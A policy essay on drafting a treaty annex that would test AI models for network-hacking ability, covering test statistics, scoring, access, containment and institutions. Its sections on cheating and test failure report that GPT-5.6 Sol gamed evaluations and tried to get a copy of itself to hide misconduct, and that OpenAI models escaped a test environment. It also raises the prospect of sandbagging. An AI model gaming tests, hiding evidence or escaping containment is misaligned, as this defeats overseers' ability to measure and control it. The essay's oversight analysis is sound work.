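Suppose the parties set the threshold at 50%, so that the duty applied to any model that could take over the network in at least half its attempts. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of its attempts and the earlier one in 30%, but ten attempts are too few to show that the newer one met the threshold and the earlier one did not.

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

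(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. Both include 50%, so either version could be on either side of the threshold. Ten attempts would settle the matter only if the model succeeded in at least nine or at most one.

The results also do not prove that the newer version was better at this task. If two models each had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, their totals after ten attempts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, another of UK AISI's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement because no model had solved it before.

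With this method, the interval excludes 50% once the observed rate differs from 50% by more than 0.98/√n, so the number of runs needed grows quickly as a model's rate approaches 50%. For example, 60 successes in 100 runs give an interval of 50.2% to 69.1%, which barely excludes 50%. But a model whose true rate is 60% will often score 58 or 59 in 100 runs, and the interval will then include 50%. To have a good chance of a clear answer, testers need about twice as many runs.

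| True success rate | Runs needed if the result matches it exactly | Runs for at least an 80% chance of a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | About 50 |
| 60% | 97 | About 200 |
| 55% | 385 | About 800 |

The cost would be manageable for most models. At 100 million tokens each, 200 attempts could use 20 billion tokens. If we assume an average price of $5 per million tokens, the runs would cost $100,000 per model, or 1% of US CAISI's yearly budget. Testing a model very close to the line would cost four times as much, and testing one exactly on it might never produce a clear result. The annex would have to include a maximum number of runs and a rule for results that were still unclear.

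Testers should also set the number of runs in advance. An institute that could stop at any time might stop just after a lucky success or a string of failures, and so choose its result without falsifying anything. Statisticians have methods for checking results partway through, but these require a stricter standard at each check, which the parties would need to agree on beforehand.

More runs on The Last Ones would only measure performance on The Last Ones more precisely. An agent might do well there because it had learned to exploit a weakness that few real companies have. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval describes how the model would do on similar questions, whereas the Wilson intervals for Mythos Preview describe only repeated attempts at the same task. The annex would therefore need several different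 test networks. In May 2026 UK AISI had two, so somebody would have to build more.

The existing test networks also lack active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. If governments mainly wanted to protect banks and power stations, a pause that depended on results from The Last Ones would be based on evidence about much easier targets.

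### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Statistics can show how uncertain a result is, but not what to do about that. Three simple rules applied to the same twenty attempts give three different outcomes.

| Rule for a pause | Earlier version, 3 of 10 | Newer version, 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds in at least half its attempts | No pause | Pause |
| The whole interval is above 50% | No pause | No pause |
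| Any part of the interval is above 50% | Pause | Pause |

Requiring the whole interval to be above the line protects developers from unjustified pauses. Pausing a model if any part of its interval is above the line protects the public, but it could stop many harmless models, especially when testers have done only a few runs. This second rule would also give developers a reason to cooperate, since more runs could clear a harmless model. The parties could combine the two rules by having a state report a model if any part of the interval was above 50% and pause it only if the whole interval was. Both versions of Mythos Preview would then have gone to the other parties for further testing, but neither would have been paused after ten attempts.

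The choice of 50% also has no scientific basis. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 13% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught therefore needs a much less capable model than one who gets a single try. Experts could give ministers a table of such figures, but ministers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

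The choice between counting full takeovers and counting steps would matter as much. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its first ten attempts (30%), but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%). If the limit were 50%, the model would pass if full takeovers were counted and fail if steps were. Counting steps gets more information from each run, because it distinguishes an agent that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 3. But steps differ in difficulty, and it is hard to explain to a parliament why completing 16 of them should stop a product launch. Full takeover is easier to defend as a measure because it describes an actual harm.

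### Why the rules on cheating belong in the text

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring rule can change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests used to score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

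METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little evidence remained on the longest tasks. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a treaty set a threshold at 24 hours, the model would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

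METR also looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend in AI, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. This was a sensible way to deal with an unreliable score, and a treaty could let a panel of experts do the same. But a government with much to lose from a pause would then attack the panel's judgement, and without an agreed rule its complaint would be fair.

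Cheating is particularly hard to score in a hacking test, where breaking rules is part of the task. Suppose an agent ignores the simulated company and instead finds the password it needs by breaking into the software that runs the simulation. This shows some skill at hacking, but not that the agent can take over a company's network. The annex could require testers to repair the fault, repeat the attempt, and report the original break-in separately. It should also contain the exact instructions given to the agent, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

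### Who would test, and who would see the results?

Developers control access to their unreleased models, so an annex would have to say what access they must give testers. With the most basic access, testers can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Deeper access might include the reasoning a model writes before it answers, versions without safeguards, or the model's internal workings. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, it had the reasoning and a version without safeguards, but under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its post. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

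A treaty would need to give an institute that found a model above the threshold the right to tell the other parties, even if the developer objected. If only the developer's home institute could test the model, other governments might suspect that institute of making little effort. Adding a second institute from another country would ease that suspicion, but the home government might worry about exposing its company's secrets. The parties could agree on a list of acceptable institutes and pick one at random for each test.

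ISED offers a useful way to decide who sees which evaluation results. It distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a model's weaknesses to fix them. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. Under a treaty, this disclosure should cover their government's interests, such as a purchase of the model for its own departments.

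The members have not yet agreed on a reporting format. According to UK AISI, they and their guests could not reach consensus in San Diego on how flexible report templates should be. Flexible templates suit researchers who run many kinds of test, but an annex would need a fixed form for at least the basic facts, so that a government could not leave out any that weakened its case. The basic facts would include the checkpoint, the number of runs, the computing allowance and any faults the testers found.

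The annex should also include rules for containing the agent during tests, because the tests themselves can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, NIST started a programme to test models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. If a treaty required every party to run hacking tests but set no containment rules, the tests could cause the kind of attack the treaty was meant to prevent.

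### How could the annex stay current?

Even the best test available could be useless a year after ratification. Earlier treaties have used four methods to deal with change, and the methods differ mainly in who can alter a state's obligations without its consent.

The simplest option is fixed text, which the parties can change only by a full amendment or a new agreement. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit never changed, but the two governments argued for years over how to measure the size of a test. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula suited to the rock in Nevada. The two governments signed a new protocol on measurement in 1990. Fixed text gives governments certainty and might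 suit the duty to report and pause, but it would suit the list of test networks very badly.

Drafters can also refer to an outside standard. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, in force since 1995, presumes that national rules are acceptable if they conform to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food body. Codex can revise its standards without an amendment to the trade agreement. But this link to trade law made Codex's technical decisions much more political. In July 1995 its members adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and the United States and Canada then relied on those limits in a trade dispute with the European Union.

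An AI annex might similarly refer to the network's guidance or to NIST AI 800-2. It might also cite NIST AI 800-3, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents as a way to make benchmark results more statistically valid. If the annex cited "the latest version" of either NIST document, the American government could change other countries' obligations by revising its own guidance. Citing a dated edition would avoid this, but somebody would then have to update the citation.

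Under simplified amendment, the parties can change a treaty by vote, without ratifying the change. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer lets them adjust the timetable for a chemical it already covers in this way. If they cannot reach consensus, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the others. The adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after they are notified. Adding a new chemical still requires a full amendment and ratification. Similarly, the parties to an AI treaty could vote to change an existing cyber threshold but have to ratify a new one for biological weapons.

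Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough states object. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards for air travel by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect after at least three months unless a majority of member states disapproves. A state that cannot follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, so other countries know about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses tacit acceptance to change its lists of chemicals, but a single objection sends a technical change to the full conference. ICAO's version would suit changes to test methods but would be risky for a pause threshold, because the country with the most dangerous model would be the most likely to declare a difference.

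An AI annex would probably need a mixture of these. The parties could put the duty in fixed text, change the threshold by vote, and let changes to elicitation and scoring take effect unless enough parties objected. A technical body could replace individual tasks on its own, as long as it published its reasons. Even so, several months may be too long to wait when a new model can get around a test. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lets the head of a technical body change certain thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council of governments approves it. A similar power would be valuable here, although governments might hesitate to let an official stop a company's product for even a month.

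### Where the tests would fail

A test is saturated when the best models all do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. UK AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks has begun to saturate. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks to keep the results comparable over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the collection on every attempt. Without it, models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle.

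In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about forty times longer over the 25 months that the Council of Europe's committee needed for its convention. The rate may not last, though Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both exceeded it. A test that was hard when negotiations began would probably be easy by the time they ended. Saturation would not matter much for a duty with a fixed threshold, since a model that always succeeds is plainly above 50%. But every leading model might soon be above the threshold, including those that companies had already sold to millions of customers. The parties would then have to pause them all or raise the threshold, and companies would press hard for them to raise it.

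Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR does not claim that the model deliberately did badly on its tests, but a future model might do so if it had learned that a high score would lead to a pause.

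METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the bad behaviour and had not trained the model to produce reasoning that looked better. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have become better at hiding it. It thinks evaluators could not check for this in an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An annex could require access to the model's reasoning and to records of how the company's staff used it. This access would be far more intrusive than running The Last Ones, and most of the institutes could not demand it.

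The annex could fail in a different way over whether to keep its tests secret. If it published its test items, they could end up in models' training data. ISED argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the items, since developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. It suggests that network members would be suitable guardians of the secret items. China and other countries outside the network would hardly accept that, because they would face a pause based on tests that only their rivals had seen.

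One solution would be for several parties to contribute networks, including at least one from each country with a leading developer. The institutes would keep the networks secret until a test and publish them afterwards, so that anyone could look for faults. Each network could then be used only once or a few times, so the parties would have to pay skilled people to build realistic new ones for as long as the treaty lasted. They would also be publishing exercises in how to attack a company, though old exercises against imaginary targets should do little harm.

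### What if the treaty limits chips instead?

Everything so far assumes that governments want a treaty about what models can do, but several people who have drafted AI treaties chose a different subject. One draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft would stop countries from building superintelligence by controlling the computing power used for training.

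The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The chip limit is consistent with the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower one and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and some well-known models released in 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit.

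The text contains seven notes that leave details to a future annex. Six concern chips:

- a precise definition of AI chips;
- a list of the equipment used to manufacture them;
- how to destroy old chips so that nobody can use them again;
- which factories and hardware to monitor, and how;
- which stages of production the monitoring covers;
- research into better ways of checking what chips are doing.

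The seventh note covers monitoring training runs, including copies of the model that inspectors could request. None of the notes calls for testing models for hacking or any other dangerous ability.

MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit models by their abilities, but they chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. An institute can test a model only once it at least partly exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or the developer may already be using it. Tests can therefore support a treaty duty to report and pause, but they come too late for a ban on creating dangerous models.

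The MIRI draft is one organisation's proposal, and most governments want nothing so strict. But others share its emphasis on hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also centres on limiting computing power, and its preamble calls for monitoring advanced hardware. Computing power appeals to treaty drafters because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and because a few companies make most of the advanced ones.

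The member institutes have little of the expertise needed for an annex on chips. Their joint exercises taught them about prompts, languages, scoring and software agents. Such an annex would need engineers who understand chip manufacturing, customs officers who can trace shipments, and inspectors who can tell from a data centre's power use or network traffic whether it is training a model. Intelligence agencies would also have to help find hidden facilities.

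The institutes could still contribute to one part of such a treaty. Better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so any fixed limit becomes weaker over time. MIRI's draft therefore allows its technical body to test models below the limit and recommend changes. Scher and colleagues add that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at a critical task. Measuring such changes is close to what the institutes already do. The same measurements would help with a cyber annex, where the parties might use computing power as a first filter for which models to test. The institutes could advise on where to set the filter, but other experts would have to write the rules for checking that developers report their computing power honestly.

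## Who could commission such an annex, and who else could write it?

No government or UN body has publicly asked the network to write an annex. But in the autumn of 2026, leaders issued two appeals that could lead to such a request, Singapore suggested a UN convention, and Britain offered its institute's expertise shortly before its year as G20 president. Several other bodies could also write an annex, and some have advantages the network lacks.

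### The two appeals

The first appeal was the Finnish and Norwegian declaration of 21 September. In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

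The leaders do not use the word "treaty" or mention the network. The network could be one of the existing mechanisms they have in mind, but so could half a dozen other bodies. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the leaders created no agency, named no thresholds and set up no compulsory testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate all three.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, may have more than one institution in mind. In the President of the Republic of Finland's announcement for Finnish readers, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he refers to international "bodies" in the plural. If he does mean several, the institutes could design tests while another body convened the states, but the plural alone is weak evidence of his intent.

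The second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, is much closer to the network's own work. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They would build it on existing mechanisms and the network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which gives the network's new name in full. The newspaper drew on a communiqué from the French presidency and does not distinguish the communiqué's wording from the Call's, so the name may appear in only one of them. Even so, the Call is the closest anyone has come to commissioning work from the network.

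The Paris signatories want the evaluations to concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Someone will have to design those formats, which gives the network's members a good reason to return to the report templates they could not agree on in San Diego.

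Ten companies signed the Paris Call, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build shutdown mechanisms into them. The promised access could help the network, which has no access of its own. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that Google and Meta did not sign.

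Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the companies' promises, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. He is probably right about the promises, but his objection matters less for a request to write technical text, because the institutes could design a report form even if no one could enforce it.

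### Which members signed?

Reports conflict on whether Japan signed the Paris Call. Global News names it among the governments that endorsed the declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office lists only the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, gives the same six. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, which may explain the confusion.

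The table follows the official lists as they stood when each appeal appeared. Both remain open to new signatories.

| Member | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Did not sign |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Signed by the president of the Commission | Did not sign |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Japan | Did not sign | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |
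| Kenya | Signed | Did not sign |
| Singapore | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |
| United States | Did not sign | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |

Canada is the only member that signed both. Of the four members that have led part of a joint testing exercise, only Singapore signed either. If only the signatories commissioned an annex, most of the governments behind it would have institutes with less experience running the tests.

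A government that has not signed may still be willing to help. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed to explore closer cooperation on testing and evaluation between UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, and hoped to find ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce work on international standards. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the network. But it gives Norway, which helped launch the Call for Control but is not a member of the network, a direct route to British expertise, so Norway may decide that it doesn't need the other nine members.

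Japan has been more cautious. According to Libnanews, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting and cited the expertise of Japan's institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government with that view might welcome a common test but oppose a shared obligation to pause models that fail it.

### A UN convention or the G20?

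A framework convention of the kind Singapore's foreign minister mentioned in September would provide a permanent body to commission such annexes. The UN climate convention, for instance, has a conference of the parties and a subsidiary body for scientific and technological advice, which can ask the climate panel for methods and recommend them to governments. An AI convention could have a similar body that the institutes could write for. Singapore would be a natural sponsor, since it signed the Call for Control and is one of the network's most active members. But it has only said that states should explore the option, and has not announced a draft resolution to start negotiations.

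UN officials were pessimistic about any such treaty in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at a UN summit on AI in Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among the 193 member states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Both spoke before the attack on Hugging Face became public and before the two appeals, so governments may now be more willing, but the divided vote on the Russian resolution in November suggests the change is small.

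Britain's G20 presidency is a more immediate opportunity. Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of the group's discussions in 2027, and his government wants to advance international standards. The G20 includes the United States, China and eight of the network's ten members, all but Kenya and Singapore. South Korea, also a network member, is due to take over in 2028. The G20 does not make treaties, but it can ask other bodies to prepare them.

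The G20 did this with taxation in 2013, when it endorsed a plan by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to places with low taxes. The OECD had about two years to produce a set of reports. The plan also included a treaty to amend many existing tax treaties at once, which about 100 governments negotiated in a separate group. They adopted the text in November 2016, a little over three years after the G20's request. China signed the treaty, but the United States, which took part in the negotiations, did not.

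This is encouraging for the network because technical experts got a clear request from a political body and a treaty followed. But the G20 countries wanted the result because they were all losing tax revenue. The G20 works by consensus, and the current American government, which rejects global governance of AI, would almost certainly block a request for a treaty annex. It might accept a request for comparable tests, which the Treasury secretary already wants to discuss with China. Britain would do better to ask for the tests and leave their legal use undecided.

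### Who else could do the writing?

A government that wanted technical text would have several places to get it. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does better than the network | Main weakness for writing an annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, including Chinese scientists | Has standing with countries outside the network | Runs no tests |
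| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | Weighs evidence from the whole field | Writes no procedures |
| ISO and IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including those of China and the United States | Has formal rules for drafting, voting and revision | Slow, and many of its experts work for companies |
| ITU | Nearly every state, and many companies | Has already adopted a benchmarking standard | Little record of comparing results between rival institutes |
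| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Has permanent staff and experience with definitions | China is not a member |
| A new institution | Whichever states join | Could have inspectors and legal powers | Does not exist |

The UN panel reports every year, and in July it warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The institutes could help, because they produce new evidence themselves. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those in AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the panel when he welcomed the Call for Control. The panel had just published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control.

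Guterres did not ask the institutes to draft anything, and he did not address the network as a body. But the institutes could use his invitation to show their methods to scientists from countries outside the network. The panel would be better suited to reviewing the institutes' work than to doing it, because its members could judge whether a test rests on sound evidence without having to run it.

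The International AI Safety Report is hardly a competitor either. UK AISI hosts its secretariat, and the report summarises research without recommending policies. It would help negotiators decide which dangers an annex should cover, but it does not specify tests, so they would then need someone else to do that.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. To approve a standard, they normally need the support of two thirds of the participating national bodies, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. This rule settles disagreements that the network's members tend to leave open. Drafting and approval often take about three years, by which time a hacking test may be out of date. Philippe Metzger, head of the IEC, told the Geneva summit that consensus had become much harder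 to reach in a more fragmented world. The two organisations usually charge for their standards, so the parties to a treaty would have to arrange free access to any standards that bound them.

The ITU may be the network's most serious rival. In March 2025 it adopted Recommendation F.748.44, which supporters describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models. They are building a testing system based on it, and the Chinese think tank CAICT leads the evaluation work. In July 2026 the ITU launched an international effort to develop the system further.

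China can therefore point to an adopted standard from a UN agency in which almost every country has a seat, while the network can offer only voluntary guidance from ten members. An adopted standard can still be a bad test. The network's institutes have published the mistakes they found when they compared results, and negotiators would need a similar record from the ITU before relying on its method. But delegates who know little about AI may be more impressed by an official standard than by a frank account of faulty prompts. If the network's members ignore the ITU, China may write much of the vocabulary for a treaty before drafting begins.

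The OECD has the best record of getting technical wording into a treaty on AI. In November 2023 its members revised their definition of an AI system, and the Council of Europe's convention uses the revised definition almost unchanged. The OECD also works on common ways of reporting AI incidents, so it would be a sensible choice to write the part of an annex on incident reporting. It does not test advanced models, so it would need the institutes' help with capability thresholds.

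A new institution could do most of these jobs if governments paid for it. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wants one and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long, it would open in 2030. Its staff would need test methods quickly and would probably begin with ones that others had already tried.

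Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he calls for governments to enforce existing European rules and computer crime laws, with large fines or prison sentences for those responsible. This is a good reason to start domestic enforcement before there is a treaty, but a weaker reason not to write an annex, because a national regulator also needs a reliable test before it can fine a company for ignoring a dangerous ability.

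### What have others proposed for the network?

Adan and colleagues saw the network as a place where members could agree on good practice and so help the formal standards bodies, rather than as a body that sets standards itself. They suggested starting with safety frameworks, in which companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In November 2024 they knew of only three companies that had published one, and they found little agreement on what a framework should contain. The institutes could test whether particular precautions work and develop ways to check that companies keep their promises.

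The members have followed the general idea more than the example. Their July 2026 guidance records agreement on practice, but none of their main shared texts sets out what a company's safety framework must contain. The EU's AI Office has gone further on its own. It supervised the drafting of a code of practice that requires developers that sign it to have such frameworks.

Adan and colleagues also hoped that joint work on evaluations would lead to shared expectations about appropriate safety thresholds, but they wanted to leave the acceptable level of risk outside the network's scope. These positions are hard to combine, because calling a threshold "appropriate" involves deciding how much risk is acceptable.

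Under one proposed bargain, the network would supply expertise and speed, while the UN and other forums would supply legitimacy and wider membership. The network clearly has the expertise, but it was slow to produce its first guidance document.

CSIS had the slightly different idea that the network should develop shared definitions, which would fit well in an annex. Regulators could then measure AI systems on the same scale, even if each government required a different level on it. CSIS compared this to safety rules for cars and aircraft. As an example of terms that need defining, it cited a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, which calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI without defining either word in technical terms.

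The members' joint exercises and guidance already do much of what CSIS proposed. A duty to pause dangerous models, however, would require more than a common scale. If Britain paused models at a success rate of 30% and another party at 70%, a company could release its model in the other country first. The parties would need at least a common minimum standard, which only their governments could choose. CSIS also saw the network as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance. That argument was reasonable in Washington in 2024, but it would not help persuade the Chinese government that the scale was neutral.

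Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) make the most ambitious proposal in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. After reviewing earlier proposals for international agreements, they recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty". Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power would face strict oversight, including audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

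The present members could do only part of this. UK AISI and US CAISI already test unreleased models, though developers can refuse. The members' joint work has been on how models behave, so they would need different specialists to audit a company's security or management. Most have no power to stop a company from doing anything. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market or withdraw it, but even the Commission has no general power to halt training in California or Shenzhen.

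The proposal also asks the institutes to apply a treaty rather than write one. That role might suit them once governments had passed the necessary laws, but the same people should probably not both write the treaty and apply it. An institute that wrote the test, ran it and then ordered the pause would have a motive to defend the test even if it was faulty. If governments wanted the network to do all three, they would need an outside body to hear appeals.

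### How could a commission work?

The Montreal Protocol's review process is a useful model. The parties must review the protocol's controls at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, choose their members and set their terms of reference. The panels report within a year, and the parties then decide what to change. Whoever commissions an AI annex could follow the same steps even before there is a treaty.

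A UN negotiating committee would be the best body to commission the annex because it could use the result directly. Until one exists, France and Canada could make the first request, since both belong to the network and signed the Paris Call. Norway and Finland, which are outside the network, should join them. Otherwise the members would largely be commissioning themselves, and other countries would have little reason to care about the result. The request would go to Britain as coordinator, and each institute would need its own government's permission to take part. Any member should be free to stay out, so that the others can proceed if the United States refuses.

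**The question.** The first request should be small. The Paris signatories need a standard form for reporting evaluation results, and the institutes could write one without deciding which models are dangerous. The next request could concern a single ability, such as hacking. It might read:

> How can a government find out whether an AI model can take over a defended company network without human help? How often would each method give the wrong answer, what would it cost, and which countries could carry it out?

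The institutes should offer two or three methods and explain the political consequences of each, as Peter Marshall did with his six designs for the nuclear monitoring system. The request should bar them from recommending the threshold for a pause. Even if they all prefer one method, they should describe the best alternative so that governments have a choice.

If the request came in January 2027, the institutes could aim to finish the report form by the summer and a first draft of the hacking test by the end of the year, around when Britain's G20 presidency ends. This is a tight schedule by the network's standards, so the institutes should deliver whatever they have on the agreed date, with disputed passages marked. Waiting for full agreement would let any member delay the work indefinitely.

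The draft should be reviewed by people who did not write it. The UN panel could comment on the science, although the General Assembly might first have to give it that task. Its 40 members could not realistically repeat the tests, so at least two institutes that did not design the tests should repeat them, one of them Chinese if Beijing allowed it. They could use open-weight models and publish their logs. Companies should be able to point out errors, but only in public, so that everyone could see what changes they requested. The ISO and IEC committee could check that the terms matched existing standards. The writers would then answer each substantial comment in writing.

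The governments that made the request would choose among the methods and set the threshold. They might reject all the methods, or ask for another trial if two institutes got very different results. The institutes' experts should be available to answer questions during this discussion but should not vote. If treaty negotiations began later, the negotiating committee could reopen any of these choices, particularly if it included countries that had no part in the first request.

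Governments may also decide not to negotiate a treaty. The institutes could then offer their draft to the ISO and IEC committee or publish it as voluntary guidance, and national regulators could use it in their own rules. Drafting the annex is therefore a fairly small risk. It would occupy a few specialists for a year, and even a rejected draft would show which disagreements between governments were really about measurement.
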